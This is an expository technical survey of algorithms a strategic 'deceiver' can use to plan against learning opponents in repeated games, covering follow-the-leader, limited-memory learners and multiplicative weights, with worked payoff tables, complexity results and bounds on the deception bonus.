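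In a small version of the game, the deceiver has two set-up actions and a third called Done. The learner can choose left, right or its own Done. The deceiver's first set-up action adds 2 to the learner's score for left and subtracts 2 from its score for right. Her second subtracts 3 from left and adds 3 to right. Each set-up round also adds so little to the score for Done that the total stays below 1 for the whole game.

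The learner therefore chooses Done only when left and right are both at exactly zero. The deceiver can get there fastest by playing the first set-up action three times and the second twice. In round six both play Done, so the deceiver gains B and the learner loses B. The deceiver earns nothing in any other round. The learner's loss lowers Done's score so far that the deceiver can't gain B again, and if she plays Done too early, she can't gain it at all.

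The full construction uses more set-up actions, each with a different prime number as its weight. With four of them, weighted 11, 13, 17 and 19, the deceiver has five actions and the learner has seven. The action weighted 11 has to balance each of the other three in a separate pair of the learner's columns. The deceiver must therefore play it a number of times divisible by 13, 17 and 19, and the smallest such number is 4,199. She must play the others 3,553, 2,717 and 2,431 times, which makes 12,900 set-up rounds, and she collects in round 12,901.

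A repeating pattern earns nothing unless it includes Done, and the first Done must come after the balance is complete, so the first pass through the pattern must contain all 12,900 set-up rounds. As the number of actions grows, the required pattern length grows faster than any fixed power of the number of actions and the size of the payoffs.

The dynamic program is also impractical for this game, because five actions and 12,901 rounds give about 3 × 10¹⁸ count vectors, far too many to store. The best plan can still be found with simple arithmetic once one notices the prime numbers. The learner has little to lose if B is in line with the other payoffs. The deceiver collects B only once, so a B of 20 averages less than 0.002 a round. The game shows that the best plan can be very long, but a long plan is a serious threat here only if B is enormous.

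### The bonus in random games

These constructed games show what is possible but not what is typical, so Ahmadi and colleagues computed the bonus against follow-the-leader in random games. For *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, they drew the deceiver's payoffs independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. For *general-sum* games, they drew both players' payoffs that way. They varied either the number of actions, with the horizon fixed at 25 rounds, or the horizon, with the number of actions fixed at three, and ran 500 trials for each combination of settings.

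The average bonus was substantially larger in zero-sum games than in general-sum games. It rose with the number of actions in zero-sum games, but was consistently low and roughly flat in general-sum games. In both, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that deception tends to help the deceiver in competitive settings, but offers little where the players can do well together.

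The way they drew the payoffs explains much of this pattern. In a zero-sum game, the deceiver can at least predict the learner's next action and play her best reply to it. On average, this earns her at least as much as her best reply to the learner's safest action would. The Stackelberg value averages zero in these games because neither side has an advantage when both have n actions, so all of her average payoff counts towards the bonus.

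In a general-sum game, an honest player already does well. She can announce the row that gives her the highest payoff when the learner best-responds, which earns her (n − 1)/(n + 1) on average when there are n rows. The best cell in her payoff matrix averages only (n² − 1)/(n² + 1), so deception can add little. The table gives the resulting limits on the average bonus per round.

| Actions per player | Zero-sum: at least | General-sum: at most |
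|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

With five or more actions, the zero-sum bonus must be larger on average, whatever the deceiver's exact plan. The limits also show that a good part of this bonus comes from knowing what a predictable opponent is about to do, which requires no lure. The experiments don't separate that part from the gains that require planning ahead.

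Prediction has no guaranteed value in a zero-sum game with a *pure equilibrium*, a pair of actions that are best replies to each other, because the learner's safest action already limits the deceiver to the Stackelberg value. When each player has three actions, 30 per cent of random zero-sum games have a pure equilibrium. *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics* (2020) cites a proof that this share falls to zero as the number of actions grows, which is consistent with the rising bonus. In random games that need not be zero-sum, the probability of at least one pure equilibrium tends to about 63 per cent.

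### Why the zero-sum result depends on the learner

The deceiver gains more in competitive games when the learner uses follow-the-leader, but this wouldn't hold for every learner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that in a zero-sum game, the deceiver can't beat the Stackelberg value by more than the learner's regret. However she divides her rounds among her actions, some fixed action by the learner would have held her to that value on average. Anything she earns beyond it counts as regret, because the learner could have avoided that loss by sticking to that action. In the guessing game, which is almost zero-sum, her bonus is 6 and the learner's regret is 6.06.

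Follow-the-leader's regret can grow in proportion to T, so the cap allows the linear growth seen in the experiments. Deng and colleagues had already proved that against a no-regret learner, the zero-sum bonus per round must shrink towards zero as the game gets longer. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) reports some gain against such learners in a random zero-sum game with 30 actions per player, but the cap still applies. In general-sum games, regret doesn't limit the bonus in this way, as Deng and colleagues' game with Top and Bottom shows. The ranking in the experiments could therefore reverse in long games against a no-regret learner.

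### What random games leave out

Independent random payoffs almost never produce the structure that makes a game interesting. The probability of drawing two identical payoffs is zero, so neither the guessing game nor the game with prime numbers could appear in the trials. A general-sum draw also could not be exactly zero-sum. The experiments describe the average case for one family of games, which does not include the worst known games.

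Real games also have actions that resemble one another. A seller who charges 10.01 can expect almost the same result as one who charges 10, whereas neighbouring actions in a random game are unrelated. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes that real-world games almost always unfold as an ordered sequence of moves. An action in the payoff table then stands for a complete plan for the game, and many plans share most of their moves. It is hard to say whether these similarities make a learner easier or harder to lure. A lure might need fewer rounds if one action can stand in for many, but nearby actions also give the learner replies nearly as good as the one the deceiver has spoiled.

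Two studies found that results depend on the kind of game. In *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) studied two players who take turns playing the best response to each other's last action until their play repeats in a cycle. They compared random games with independent payoffs, zero-sum games, games in which both players want the same thing, and games that treat the players symmetrically. The typical pattern of cycles differed strongly between these kinds. In *Run the GAMUT*, Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues built a collection of game generators for testing algorithms, and found that the same algorithm's performance varied surprisingly widely across sets of games. Neither work measures the deception bonus, but both make it risky to apply an average from one family of games to another.

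Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, tested people against learning programs in a Cournot duopoly, a game in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises. The game is general-sum, the kind in which there was little to gain in the random trials. The players didn't know which rule their opponent followed, yet they often tried to steer it, and every program except one that imitated successful play proved exploitable, including follow-the-leader, under the name of fictitious play. Some or all of what the players gained may have been Stackelberg value, since a firm that can commit to a high output earns more in a Cournot duopoly than one that can't. The result is therefore compatible with the low bonus in random general-sum games, but it shows that a learner can be exploited even when the bonus is small, because the bonus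 leaves out everything a deceiver could have earned by honest commitment.

The average bonus is also a poor predictor of the bonus in any single game. The error bars in the experiments show how precisely 500 trials estimate the mean, but two games drawn in the same way can still have very different bonuses. With three actions and 25 rounds, the dynamic program has only 3,276 entries, so a defender who knows the payoffs can compute the exact bonus for the game the learner will play instead of relying on the average.

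## Learners that remember only recent rounds

Follow-the-leader gives the first round as much weight as the latest one. A learner that expects the other player to change may instead use only the last m rounds. Forgetting older rounds removes outdated evidence, but it also lets a deceiver use the same trick many times.

In the guessing game with a trap, the deceiver can collect the trap's prize, B, only once against a learner that remembers every round, but repeatedly against one that remembers only the last two. Against the second learner, she follows the trap by hiding right, then left, and wins a point each time. By then the learner has forgotten the trap and the two hands are level, so it sits out again. She can repeat this throughout the game, earning B + 2 every three rounds. With B = 1,000, she earns 3,007 points over ten rounds, compared with 1,009 against the learner that remembers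 every round.

### Planning with the last m actions

Because order determines which action the learner forgets next, the deceiver's state is the *window*, the list (a₁, …, a_m) of her last m actions from oldest to newest. Let V[t, (a₁, …, a_m)] be the most she can have earned in t rounds that end with this window. Once t is larger than m, Ahmadi and colleagues compute it from the round before:

$$V[t,(a_1,\dots,a_m)]=\max_{a}\Big(V[t-1,(a,a_1,\dots,a_{m-1})]+\bar u_D\big(a_m,f_m(a,a_1,\dots,a_{m-1})\big)\Big).$$

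Here f_m gives the learner's response to a window, and a is the action that the learner has just forgotten. The window already contains her latest action, a_m, so a is the only thing left to choose. In the first m rounds the learner has forgotten nothing, so each list of actions has only one possible past, and the program adds up the payoffs.

The running time is

$$O\!\left(k_A^{\,m+2}\,k_B\,T\right).$$

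The table has an entry for each of the k_A^m windows in each of T rounds. For each entry, the program compares k_A forgotten actions, again allowing k_A k_B steps per comparison. With two actions, a memory of 10 and 1,000 rounds, the table has about a million entries. But each extra round of memory multiplies its size by k_A, and with three actions and a memory of 20 there are 3.5 billion windows per round. If m is at least T, the learner never forgets, and the dynamic program over counts is enough.

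In an endless game where later payoffs count for less, a deceiver gains nothing by remembering more rounds than the learner does. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that against opponents who remember κ rounds, some best response also uses only the last κ rounds. In a game with a fixed end, the deceiver also needs to know how many rounds are left, which is why V includes t.

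### A graph for the pool shark

The same planning problem can be represented as a graph whose nodes are windows. Each node has one edge for every action the deceiver can play next. The edge leads to the window that results from that action, and its weight is her payoff for the action against the learner's response. A plan for the game is a walk through the graph, and the sum of the weights along the walk is her total payoff after the first m rounds.

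The pool hall gives the smallest interesting graph. Here are the payoffs, again adapted from Ahmadi and colleagues, with the shark's prize for beating a stranger who has bet set at B = 5:

| | Stranger stays out | Stranger bets |
|---|---|---|
| **Shark plays badly** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Shark plays well** | 1, just over 1 | 5, 0 |

A stranger who remembers one round bets if she played it badly and stays out if she played it well. The graph has two nodes, "badly" and "well", named after her last action. At "badly" the stranger bets, so the edge back to "badly" has weight 0 and the edge to "well" has weight 5. At "well" he stays out, so the edge to "badly" has weight 0 and the edge back to "well" has weight 1.

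The graph has three cycles that don't repeat a node. Staying at "badly" earns 0 a round, and staying at "well" earns 1. Alternating between the two earns 5 and then 0, an average of 2.5 a round.

A shark who picks her best reply in every round never finds the third cycle. A bad round earns her nothing whether or not the stranger bets, so she always plays well and earns 1 a round. Alternating would earn her B/2 a round, so her loss grows without limit as the prize B increases.

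Best-responding in every round works much better in zero-sum games against a no-regret learner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that its total then falls short of the best possible by at most the learner's regret. This guarantee often doesn't cover a learner with a short memory. In the guessing game, for instance, a learner that remembers two rounds can lose half a point a round forever, even though it would lose nothing by sitting out.

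The shark's payoff depends on the order of her moves as well as their proportions. If she decided each round by a fair coin toss without telling the stranger, she would play well just as often as when she alternates, but would average only 1.5. The most she can average with unannounced odds is about 1.56, by playing well with probability 5/8. If she announced her odds, she would again earn almost as much as by alternating, but a stranger who remembers only one round can't work them out for himself.

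The next table shows what three repeating patterns earn per round against strangers who remember different numbers of recent rounds. The highest figure in each column is the best long-run average any plan can achieve.

| Pattern | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always well | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Badly, well | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Badly, badly, well | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

A stranger who remembers two rounds stays out when he has seen the shark play well once and badly once, so he never bets against a shark who alternates between the two. She has to play badly twice in a row to draw him in. A stranger who remembers three rounds is as easy to exploit as one who remembers a single round. A defender therefore can't assume that exposure rises or falls steadily with memory. An attack planned for the wrong memory length m can earn less than simply playing well.

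### Repeating the best cycle

In a long game, the deceiver can do almost as well as possible by repeating the cycle with the highest average payoff. The best plan traces a walk through the graph, and we can cut out a loop each time the walk returns to a window it has already visited. No loop averages more than the best cycle. The remaining path visits each window at most once, so it has fewer than k_A^m steps. Only this path and the first m rounds can average more than the best cycle.

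Let OPT be the highest total payoff possible, and suppose all of the deceiver's payoffs lie between 0 and H. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that repeating the best cycle earns at least

$$\mathrm{OPT}-(3k_A^m+m)H,$$

or OPT − O(k_A^m H). The loss doesn't grow with T, so the average payoff approaches the best possible as the game gets longer. In the pool game with a memory of one, the formula allows a loss of 35 points, although alternating from a bad first round never loses more than 1. With three actions and a memory of 10, it allows a loss of about 177,000 times H, so it guarantees nothing until the game is longer than that.

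This argument requires the graph to be finite. If a learner never forgets, its running totals can grow without limit, so no finite graph covers them all. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis pose the open question of when short repeating plans come close to the best long-run average against such learners.

### Finding the cycle

A graph can have far too many cycles to check one by one. Karp (1978) found a way around this for the cycle with the lowest average weight, and reversing the signs gives the highest. Pick any starting node, and let N be the number of nodes. Let D_l(v) be the largest total weight of any walk with exactly l edges from the start to node v, or minus infinity if there is none. Each D_{l+1} follows from D_l by trying every possible last edge. The highest average is then

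$$\lambda=\max_v\;\min_{0\le l<N}\frac{D_N(v)-D_l(v)}{N-l}.$$

The formula is easiest to understand after subtracting λ from every edge, so that the best cycle averages zero. Going around a loop can then never raise a walk's total. For every node, some walk with fewer than N edges therefore has a total at least as high as that of any walk with N edges, so the inner minimum is at most zero. For some node on the best cycle, a walk with N edges matches the best total of the shorter walks, so the minimum is exactly zero.

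In the pool game N is 2. Starting from "badly", the best one-edge walk to "badly" earns 0 and the best one to "well" earns 5. The best two-edge walks earn 5 to "badly" and 6 to "well". For "badly" the two fractions are (5 − 0)/2 = 2.5 and (5 − 0)/1 = 5, so the minimum is 2.5. For "well" the only finite fraction is (6 − 5)/1 = 1, so the minimum is 1. The larger of the two minimums is 2.5, as expected.

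Karp recovers the cycle itself by taking the best N-edge walk to the winning node and extracting a loop of N − l edges from it. *A note on finding minimum mean cycle* (Chaturvedi and McConnell, 2017) corrected an error in the extraction, and Ahmadi and colleagues use the corrected version.

It matters that the goal is the highest average, because finding the cycle with the lowest total weight is NP-complete, although the two problems look alike, as Altschuler and Parrilo (2020) point out in *Approximating Min-Mean-Cycle for low-diameter graphs in near-optimal time and memory*. *Approximating the minimum cycle mean* (2013) notes that the averaging version is basically equivalent to solving a Markov decision process without chance. The process involves no chance even if the learner randomizes, because the next window depends only on the deceiver's own action.

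Karp's algorithm takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of edges, which is k_A^{2m+1} for a graph of windows. With two actions and a memory of 20 rounds, that is about 2 trillion steps for a graph with only about 2 million edges. An algorithm in *Negative-Weight Single-Source Shortest Paths in Near-Linear Time* (2023) finds the exact answer in time proportional to the number of edges, up to logarithmic factors.

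Altschuler and Parrilo find an approximate answer at a similar speed if every node is only a few steps from every other. Graphs of windows fit this condition well because the deceiver can replace the whole window in m moves, so 20 steps are enough to get between any two of a million nodes. But the number of nodes still grows exponentially with m.

### Long memories and half the best payoff

For long memories, Ahmadi and colleagues avoid the windows and accept a plan that may earn only half of OPT. They divide the game into blocks of m rounds, the last of which may be shorter. The best plan must earn at least half of its total in either the odd-numbered blocks or the even-numbered ones. So the deceiver uses one set of blocks only to prepare the learner for the other.

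This works because m rounds are enough to replace everything the learner remembers. The algorithm finds the sequence of 2m actions that earns the most in its second half. Repeating this sequence from the start earns at least as much in the even blocks as the best plan earns there. To earn in the odd blocks instead, she first plays the m actions that earn the most against a learner with no history, then repeats the same 2m actions. The algorithm adjusts the ending to fit the last block and picks whichever of the two plans earns more.

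The program can find the sequence by keeping two counts, one of the preparatory actions that the learner still remembers and one of the actions in the current block. At each step, it chooses which preparatory action drops out of memory and which new action replaces it. It can choose freely because the order of the first half affects only when each action drops out. With two actions and a memory of 50 rounds, the table needs 23,426 entries, whereas there are about 10¹⁵ possible windows. The running time is O(k_B k_A³(m + 2k_A)^{2k_A}), which is polynomial in m when the number of actions is fixed.

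In the pool game with a memory of one, the algorithm chooses the sequence "badly, well", and repeating it is the best plan. If the prize falls from 5 to 1.1, the algorithm still chooses "badly, well", because it doesn't count what the first half of the sequence earns. It averages 0.55 a round, while always playing well would earn 1. As the prize approaches 1, the algorithm earns only about half of what is possible.

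A defender can also use the guarantee as an upper limit, because no plan can earn more than twice what the algorithm's plan earns. But the guarantee holds only if payoffs are never negative, and adding a constant to remove negative payoffs weakens it. For example, the best plan against a learner that remembers two rounds earns 0.5 a round in the original guessing game. Adding 1 to every payoff raises this to 1.5, so the algorithm's plan is guaranteed only 0.75, which is −0.25 on the original scale. The guarantee also applies to the total payoff rather than the deception bonus, so it may not establish whether there is any bonus.

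### Getting closer to the best payoff

The half-payoff algorithm spends as much time preparing as collecting. A second approximation by Ahmadi and colleagues reduces the share spent on preparation to a chosen fraction ε by using blocks of m/ε rounds, rounded up. It tries every sequence of that length, keeps the one that earns the most after its first m rounds, and repeats it. The total is at least

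$$(1-\varepsilon)(\mathrm{OPT}-mH).$$

With two actions, a memory of 2 and ε = 0.1, a block has 20 rounds and about a million possible sequences. With a memory of 10, it has 100 rounds and about 10³⁰ sequences. The window program can find the best block without trying every sequence if it starts every window at zero after round m. For a memory of 10, it needs fewer than 100,000 table entries.

The table compares the four methods, with the running times from the paper.

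| Method | Guaranteed payoff | Running time | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window dynamic program | OPT | O(k_A^{m+2} k_B T) | m small, T moderate |
| Best cycle | OPT − O(k_A^m H) | O(k_A^{2m+1} + k_A^m(m + k_A k_B)) | m small, T very large |
| Repeated long block | (1 − ε)(OPT − mH) | O(k_A^{⌈m/ε⌉+1} k_B⌈m/ε⌉) | m very small, T very large |
| Odd or even blocks | OPT/2 | O(k_B k_A³(m + 2k_A)^{2k_A}) | m large |

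In very long games, the best cycle is usually preferable to the repeated block because the cycle's loss stays fixed, while the block loses a share of every round's payoff. If ε is one half or less, trying every block also takes longer than running Karp's algorithm.

Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can guarantee more than half of OPT in time polynomial in m. Preparing for one block and collecting in the next two would guarantee about two thirds of OPT, but the actions in the first collecting block drop out of memory during the second, so their order affects both blocks and two sets of counts are not enough to describe it. The NP-hardness result for follow-the-leader doesn't apply, because here the number of actions is fixed and only the memory grows.

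## Learners that shift their behaviour gradually

A follow-the-leader learner keeps playing the same action until another action's running total overtakes it, then switches completely. Multiplicative weights makes this change gradual. In round t, the learner plays action i with probability

$$y_i(t)=\frac{e^{\eta S_i(t)}}{\sum_j e^{\eta S_j(t)}},\qquad S_i(t)=\sum_{s<t}u_L(a_s,b_i).$$

S_i(t) is what the learner would have earned so far by always playing action i. The *learning rate* η sets how strongly the learner reacts to differences between these totals. In the guessing game, after the deceiver hides the coin on the right once, the learner's next move is as follows.

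| Learning rate η | Guess left | Guess right | Sit out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| 1 | 9% | 66% | 25% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The rule is almost follow-the-leader when the learning rate η is high, but no single round matters much when η is low. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, one round can change the odds between two actions by a factor of at most e^{2η}, which is about 1.22 when η is 0.1.

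The deceiver's counts still determine the totals, so the dynamic program over counts works as before. But there is no longer a threshold, so nudging the learner back and forth across a tie changes its behaviour only slightly each time. The deceiver profits from these nudges against follow-the-leader, where each one changes the learner's behaviour completely.

A smooth response also lets an analyst use calculus. If the rounds become very short, the sum in S_i becomes an integral and the rule becomes *replicator dynamics*:

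$$\frac{dy_i}{dt}=\eta\,y_i\Big(u_L(x,b_i)-\sum_j y_j\,u_L(x,b_j)\Big),$$

where x is the deceiver's current mixed strategy. An action's probability grows while it earns more than the learner's average and shrinks while it earns less.

### In zero-sum games, only total play matters

Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, found the deceiver's best plan against replicator dynamics in any zero-sum game. Their proof uses a smoothed version of the learner's highest total:

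$$\Phi(S)=\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_i e^{\eta S_i}.$$

Φ always lies between the highest total and that total plus (ln n)/η, where n is the number of actions the learner has. When the totals change, Φ changes at the rate Σ y_i dS_i/dt, which is exactly what the learner is earning at that moment. In a zero-sum game the deceiver earns the negative of that, so her earnings over the whole game equal the fall in Φ:

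$$R=\Phi(S(0))-\Phi(S(T))=\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\ln n-\ln\sum_i e^{-\eta T\,u_D(\bar x,b_i)}\Big].$$

Here x̄ is the deceiver's average strategy over the game. The formula depends on her plan only through x̄, so any plan with that average earns her the same amount as playing x̄ throughout.

Removing the option to sit out makes the guessing game zero-sum, with value zero. Suppose η is 0.1, the game lasts 1,000 units of time, and the deceiver lures the learner by hiding the coin on the left for the first half. The learner soon guesses left almost every time, and the deceiver loses 493 points. In the second half she hides the coin on the right while the learner is still guessing left, and she wins 493 points. She ends with zero, which she could have had by playing even odds throughout.

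The best constant strategy is easy to compute. The deceiver finds it by minimizing the second logarithm in the formula, which is a convex function of x̄, so a search can't get stuck at a false minimum. Assos and colleagues gave a running time that didn't depend on the horizon. *No Coin Left Behind* corrects this, because the function bends more sharply as the game gets longer, which multiplies the running time by roughly (ηT)² but keeps it polynomial.

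The formula also gives an upper bound on her gain. Φ(S(T)) is at least the learner's highest final total, and in a zero-sum game some action always has a total of at least −TV, where V is the Stackelberg value. Her best plan therefore earns between TV and TV + (ln n)/η.

### What she can still earn in zero-sum games

The deceiver can get part of this limited gain without tricking the learner. If the learner in the coin game without sitting out is given a third action, a blunder that always loses it 1 point and earns the deceiver 1, it starts by playing each action a third of the time and only gradually abandons the blunder. A deceiver who plays even odds collects about 4.2 points before then at a learning rate of η = 0.1. At η = 0.01, the learner takes ten times as long and loses about ten times as much.

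*No Coin Left Behind* calls gains of this kind *passive surplus*. When the deceiver plays a fixed strategy that guarantees it V, these gains grow in proportion to 1/η and to the number of the learner's actions that are not best replies. If every action is a best reply, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors and the coin game without the blunder, there is no passive surplus because the learner can't make a mistake.

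A deceiver can still earn points in such games because a real learner updates only between rounds. Take the coin game with η = 0.1. While the learner is guessing at even odds, she hides the coin on the right and earns nothing on average. The learner then guesses the right-hand side with probability 0.55, so she hides the coin on the left and earns 0.1 on average. The counts are now equal again, and she repeats the two moves. Assos and colleagues work through this example and find that she averages tanh(η)/2 per round, or about η/2. Over 1,000 rounds at η = 0.1, she earns 49.8 points on average.

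This is *active surplus*, which is what remains of the plan that wins half a point a round against follow-the-leader. In the original guessing game, even this surplus runs out, because the learner's small payoff for sitting out keeps adding up. At η = 0.1, alternating earns the deceiver only about 55 points in total, however long the game lasts.

The deceiver can find these gains by playing her best reply in every round, without a sophisticated planner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that this falls short of the best plan by at most the learner's regret. This is because her best reply to any mixture the learner plays earns at least V, and no plan can earn more than TV plus the learner's regret. In the coin game, best replies produce the alternating plan because once she has hidden the coin on one side, the learner leans that way, and the other side becomes her best reply.

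She does not need to randomize either. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that she can collect the passive surplus by playing each action roughly as often as the mixed strategy would, in any order. Rounding the counts to whole numbers lowers her total by at most one point per action used, if payoffs lie between −1 and 1. In the game with the blunder, she earns at least 4.05 points by playing left 500 times and right 500 times, even if she plays all the lefts first. Active surplus is more sensitive to order, and their plan keeps the number of times she has played each action within one of its target share throughout the game.

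### Choosing a learning rate

The two kinds of surplus pull the learner's designer in opposite directions. A fast learner abandons bad actions quickly but swings too far after each round. Assos and colleagues prove that with payoffs between −1 and 1, playing in rounds adds at most ηT/2 to what the deceiver could earn in continuous time. Adding this to the continuous-time limit gives a cap on her total gain above TV. For a learner with three actions and a game of 10,000 rounds, the caps are:

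| Learning rate η | Continuous-time limit, (ln 3)/η | Most that rounds can add, ηT/2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,099 | 5 | 1,104 |
| 0.0148 | 74 | 74 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 500 | 511 |

The best learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. With that rate, the cap on the deceiver's total gain grows in proportion to √T. If the cap is 148 points over 10,000 rounds, the deceiver gains at most 0.015 points a round on average. In a zero-sum game, a defender can calculate this cap without solving a planning problem.

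Lower bounds are much less informative about the size of the surplus. *No Coin Left Behind* proves that in random zero-sum games with payoffs between −1 and 1, a deceiver can very probably secure active surplus proportional to ηT if η is small enough. But the guaranteed constant of proportionality is divided by the sixth power of the number of cells in the payoff table, and with three actions per player it is below 1/3,000,000 for multiplicative weights.

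Changing the update rule at a fixed η can reduce one kind of exposure while increasing another. Multiplicative weights is one of the *follow-the-regularized-leader* rules, which maximize past payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. Its penalty is based on entropy, and it never gives any action a probability of exactly zero. A squared penalty lets the learner stop playing bad actions entirely. At η = 0.1, a learner with this penalty abandons the blunder after five rounds and loses only 1 point to it, compared with 4.2 under multiplicative weights. But it also reacts twice as strongly in the coin game, so alternating earns twice as much against it.

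Noise in the learner's totals prevents the deceiver from predicting its exact probabilities. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies noisy learners whose learning rate η_t falls during the game. Under certain conditions on the noise and the rates, a fixed strategy chosen without regard to the horizon earns at most a constant. A deceiver who knows how the learner responds on average can do better. If that average response is profitable for her, she gains at least in proportion to 1/η_T. Otherwise, if the learner is responsive and stable enough, she can alternate and gain at least in proportion to the sum of all the learning rates. With η_t = 1/√t, both amounts grow like √T, so noise doesn't limit her gains to slower growth than a noiseless learner already can.

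### When the order of play matters

Outside zero-sum games, a lure can earn more than it costs. Overman (2026), in *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games*, studies the simplest departure from zero-sum, in which the two players' payoffs add up to a number for the deceiver's action times a number for the learner's:

$$u_D(a,b)+u_L(a,b)=p(a)\,q(b).$$

The deceiver's earnings against replicator dynamics are then the fall in Φ plus the integral over time of p(x)q(y), the product of the two players' current averages. The fall in Φ still depends only on total play, but the integral can depend on the order of her actions, because its value depends on which action she is playing when the learner reaches a given state.

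Overman's smallest example makes the mechanism plain:

| | Learner's first action | Learner's second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Train** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Harvest** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Training earns the deceiver nothing, but it rewards the learner for its second action. Harvesting pays her only when the learner plays that action. The learner earns nothing from either action while she harvests, so its totals stay where training left them. If she trains for a time τ and then harvests until T, she earns

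$$R(\tau)=\frac{T-\tau}{1+e^{-\eta\tau}}.$$

The numerator is the time left for harvesting. Dividing by the denominator multiplies that time by the probability that the learner plays its second action. Longer training raises this probability but leaves less time to profit from it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best switching time:

$$\eta(T-\tau)=1+e^{\eta\tau}.$$

When ηT is 4, the solution is τ ≈ 0.20T. At time τ, the learner plays its second action 69 per cent of the time. The deceiver earns 0.55T over the whole game. The most she can earn with a constant strategy is 0.5T, by harvesting from the start.

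The order of training and harvesting affects earnings even when training takes the same 20 per cent of the time. Training first earns 0.55T, mixing the two actions in fixed proportions throughout earns 0.48T, and harvesting first earns only 0.40T, because the training then comes too late to be useful. In a zero-sum game, all three plans would earn the same.

The advantage depends on how quickly the learner adapts:

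| ηT | Best share of time spent training | Train, then harvest | Best constant strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0 | 0.50T | 0.50T |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.55T | 0.50T |
| 40 | 0.09 | 0.89T | 0.75T |
| 400 | 0.015 | 0.98T | 0.92T |

A very slow learner isn't worth training, while a fast one needs little training and keeps its new habit for the rest of the game. Occasional training mixed in with the harvesting also works well against a fast learner, so the gap between the last two columns narrows again at the bottom of the table.

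The deceiver gets no deception bonus from any of these plans. If she could announce that she would train with some tiny probability, a learner that best-responds would always play its second action, and she would earn almost 1 per unit of time. The Stackelberg value is therefore 1, compared with the 0.55 she earns when ηT is 4. She loses some of that value because the learner must discover her strategy for itself, and planning ahead recovers part of the loss.

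Overman proves that when each player has two actions, the deceiver never needs to switch more than once, so to find her best plan she only has to choose the order and when to switch. But when the learner has many actions, finding the best plan is NP-hard.

### Beating the Stackelberg value

The deceiver also cannot earn a substantial bonus against a no-regret learner that has only two actions. Deng and colleagues prove this using swap regret, which measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each of its actions with the best substitute wherever it played that action. With two actions, the learner can replace the first with the second, replace the second with the first, or exchange them. Either replacement alone amounts to always playing one action, which would gain a no-regret learner little. Exchanging the actions gains the sum of these two amounts, so it also gains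 little. The learner therefore has low swap regret, which limits the deceiver to about V a round.

A third action breaks the argument, because the learner can then have swaps worth making even when no single action would have done better overall. These are the payoffs in Deng and colleagues' game, with a small payoff set to 0.1:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
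| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The deceiver wants the learner to play Right while she plays Bottom. If she announces that she will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner plays Middle and she loses 2 a round. If she announces that she will play Bottom half the time or less, no reply earns her more than zero on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

Now let her play Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500 against follow-the-leader, with ties going to the leftmost column.

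| Rounds played | Left's total | Middle's total | Right's total | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | She plays Top, the learner plays Left, and she earns 0 a round |
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | She switches to Bottom, but the learner stays with Left |
| 551 | −1 | −449 | 0 | The learner moves to Right, and she earns 2 a round |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | The game ends |

She earns 898 points. Left matters only in the first half, when it keeps the learner from playing Right, which would lose her 2 points a round against Top. Left's advantage has to be small so that it disappears soon after she switches. Middle's total returns to zero only as the game ends.

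The same plan works against multiplicative weights, but the deceiver loses some points because the learner switches actions gradually. At η = 0.1, the learner is slow to settle on Left and starts trying Middle shortly before the end, so the deceiver earns about 730 points. In longer games, these losses become a smaller share of the total.

A defender who checked only ordinary regret would see almost no sign of this. The follow-the-leader learner finishes with −1 point, and its best single action would have earned 0, so its regret is 1. But it would have earned 449 more points by playing Middle every time it played Right.

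### The best plan as a path

Deng and colleagues treat the general problem as one of steering a point whose coordinates are the learner's n running totals, each divided by T. The point starts at the origin. Each of the deceiver's actions moves it in a fixed direction, and by mixing actions she can move it in any direction in between. The space has n regions, one for each learner action. While the point is in region i, total i is the highest, so the learner plays action i and the deceiver earns her payoff against it.

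Several simplifications shrink the search. Only differences between totals matter, so n − 1 coordinates are enough. Within one region, the deceiver can replace any path with a straight line between the same endpoints, because the learner plays the same action throughout and the deceiver's total play is unchanged. The deceiver therefore needs to change direction only at a border between regions. In the game above, this merges the first 550 rounds into one step in which the deceiver plays Top ten times as often as Bottom. Left and Right stay tied during that step, and the idealized problem lets the deceiver choose which of them the learner plays, since a slight change of direction would break the tie. In the second step, which covers the rest of the game, the deceiver plays only Bottom.

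The regions also look the same at every scale. If a path returns to its starting point, the deceiver can repeat it forever. If it ends in the same direction from the origin as it started but twice as far away, she can follow it again at twice the size and earn the same average payoff. Deng and colleagues conjecture that one of two forms is always optimal: a path from the origin with at most n steps, or a loop or expanding spiral with at most n steps per turn.

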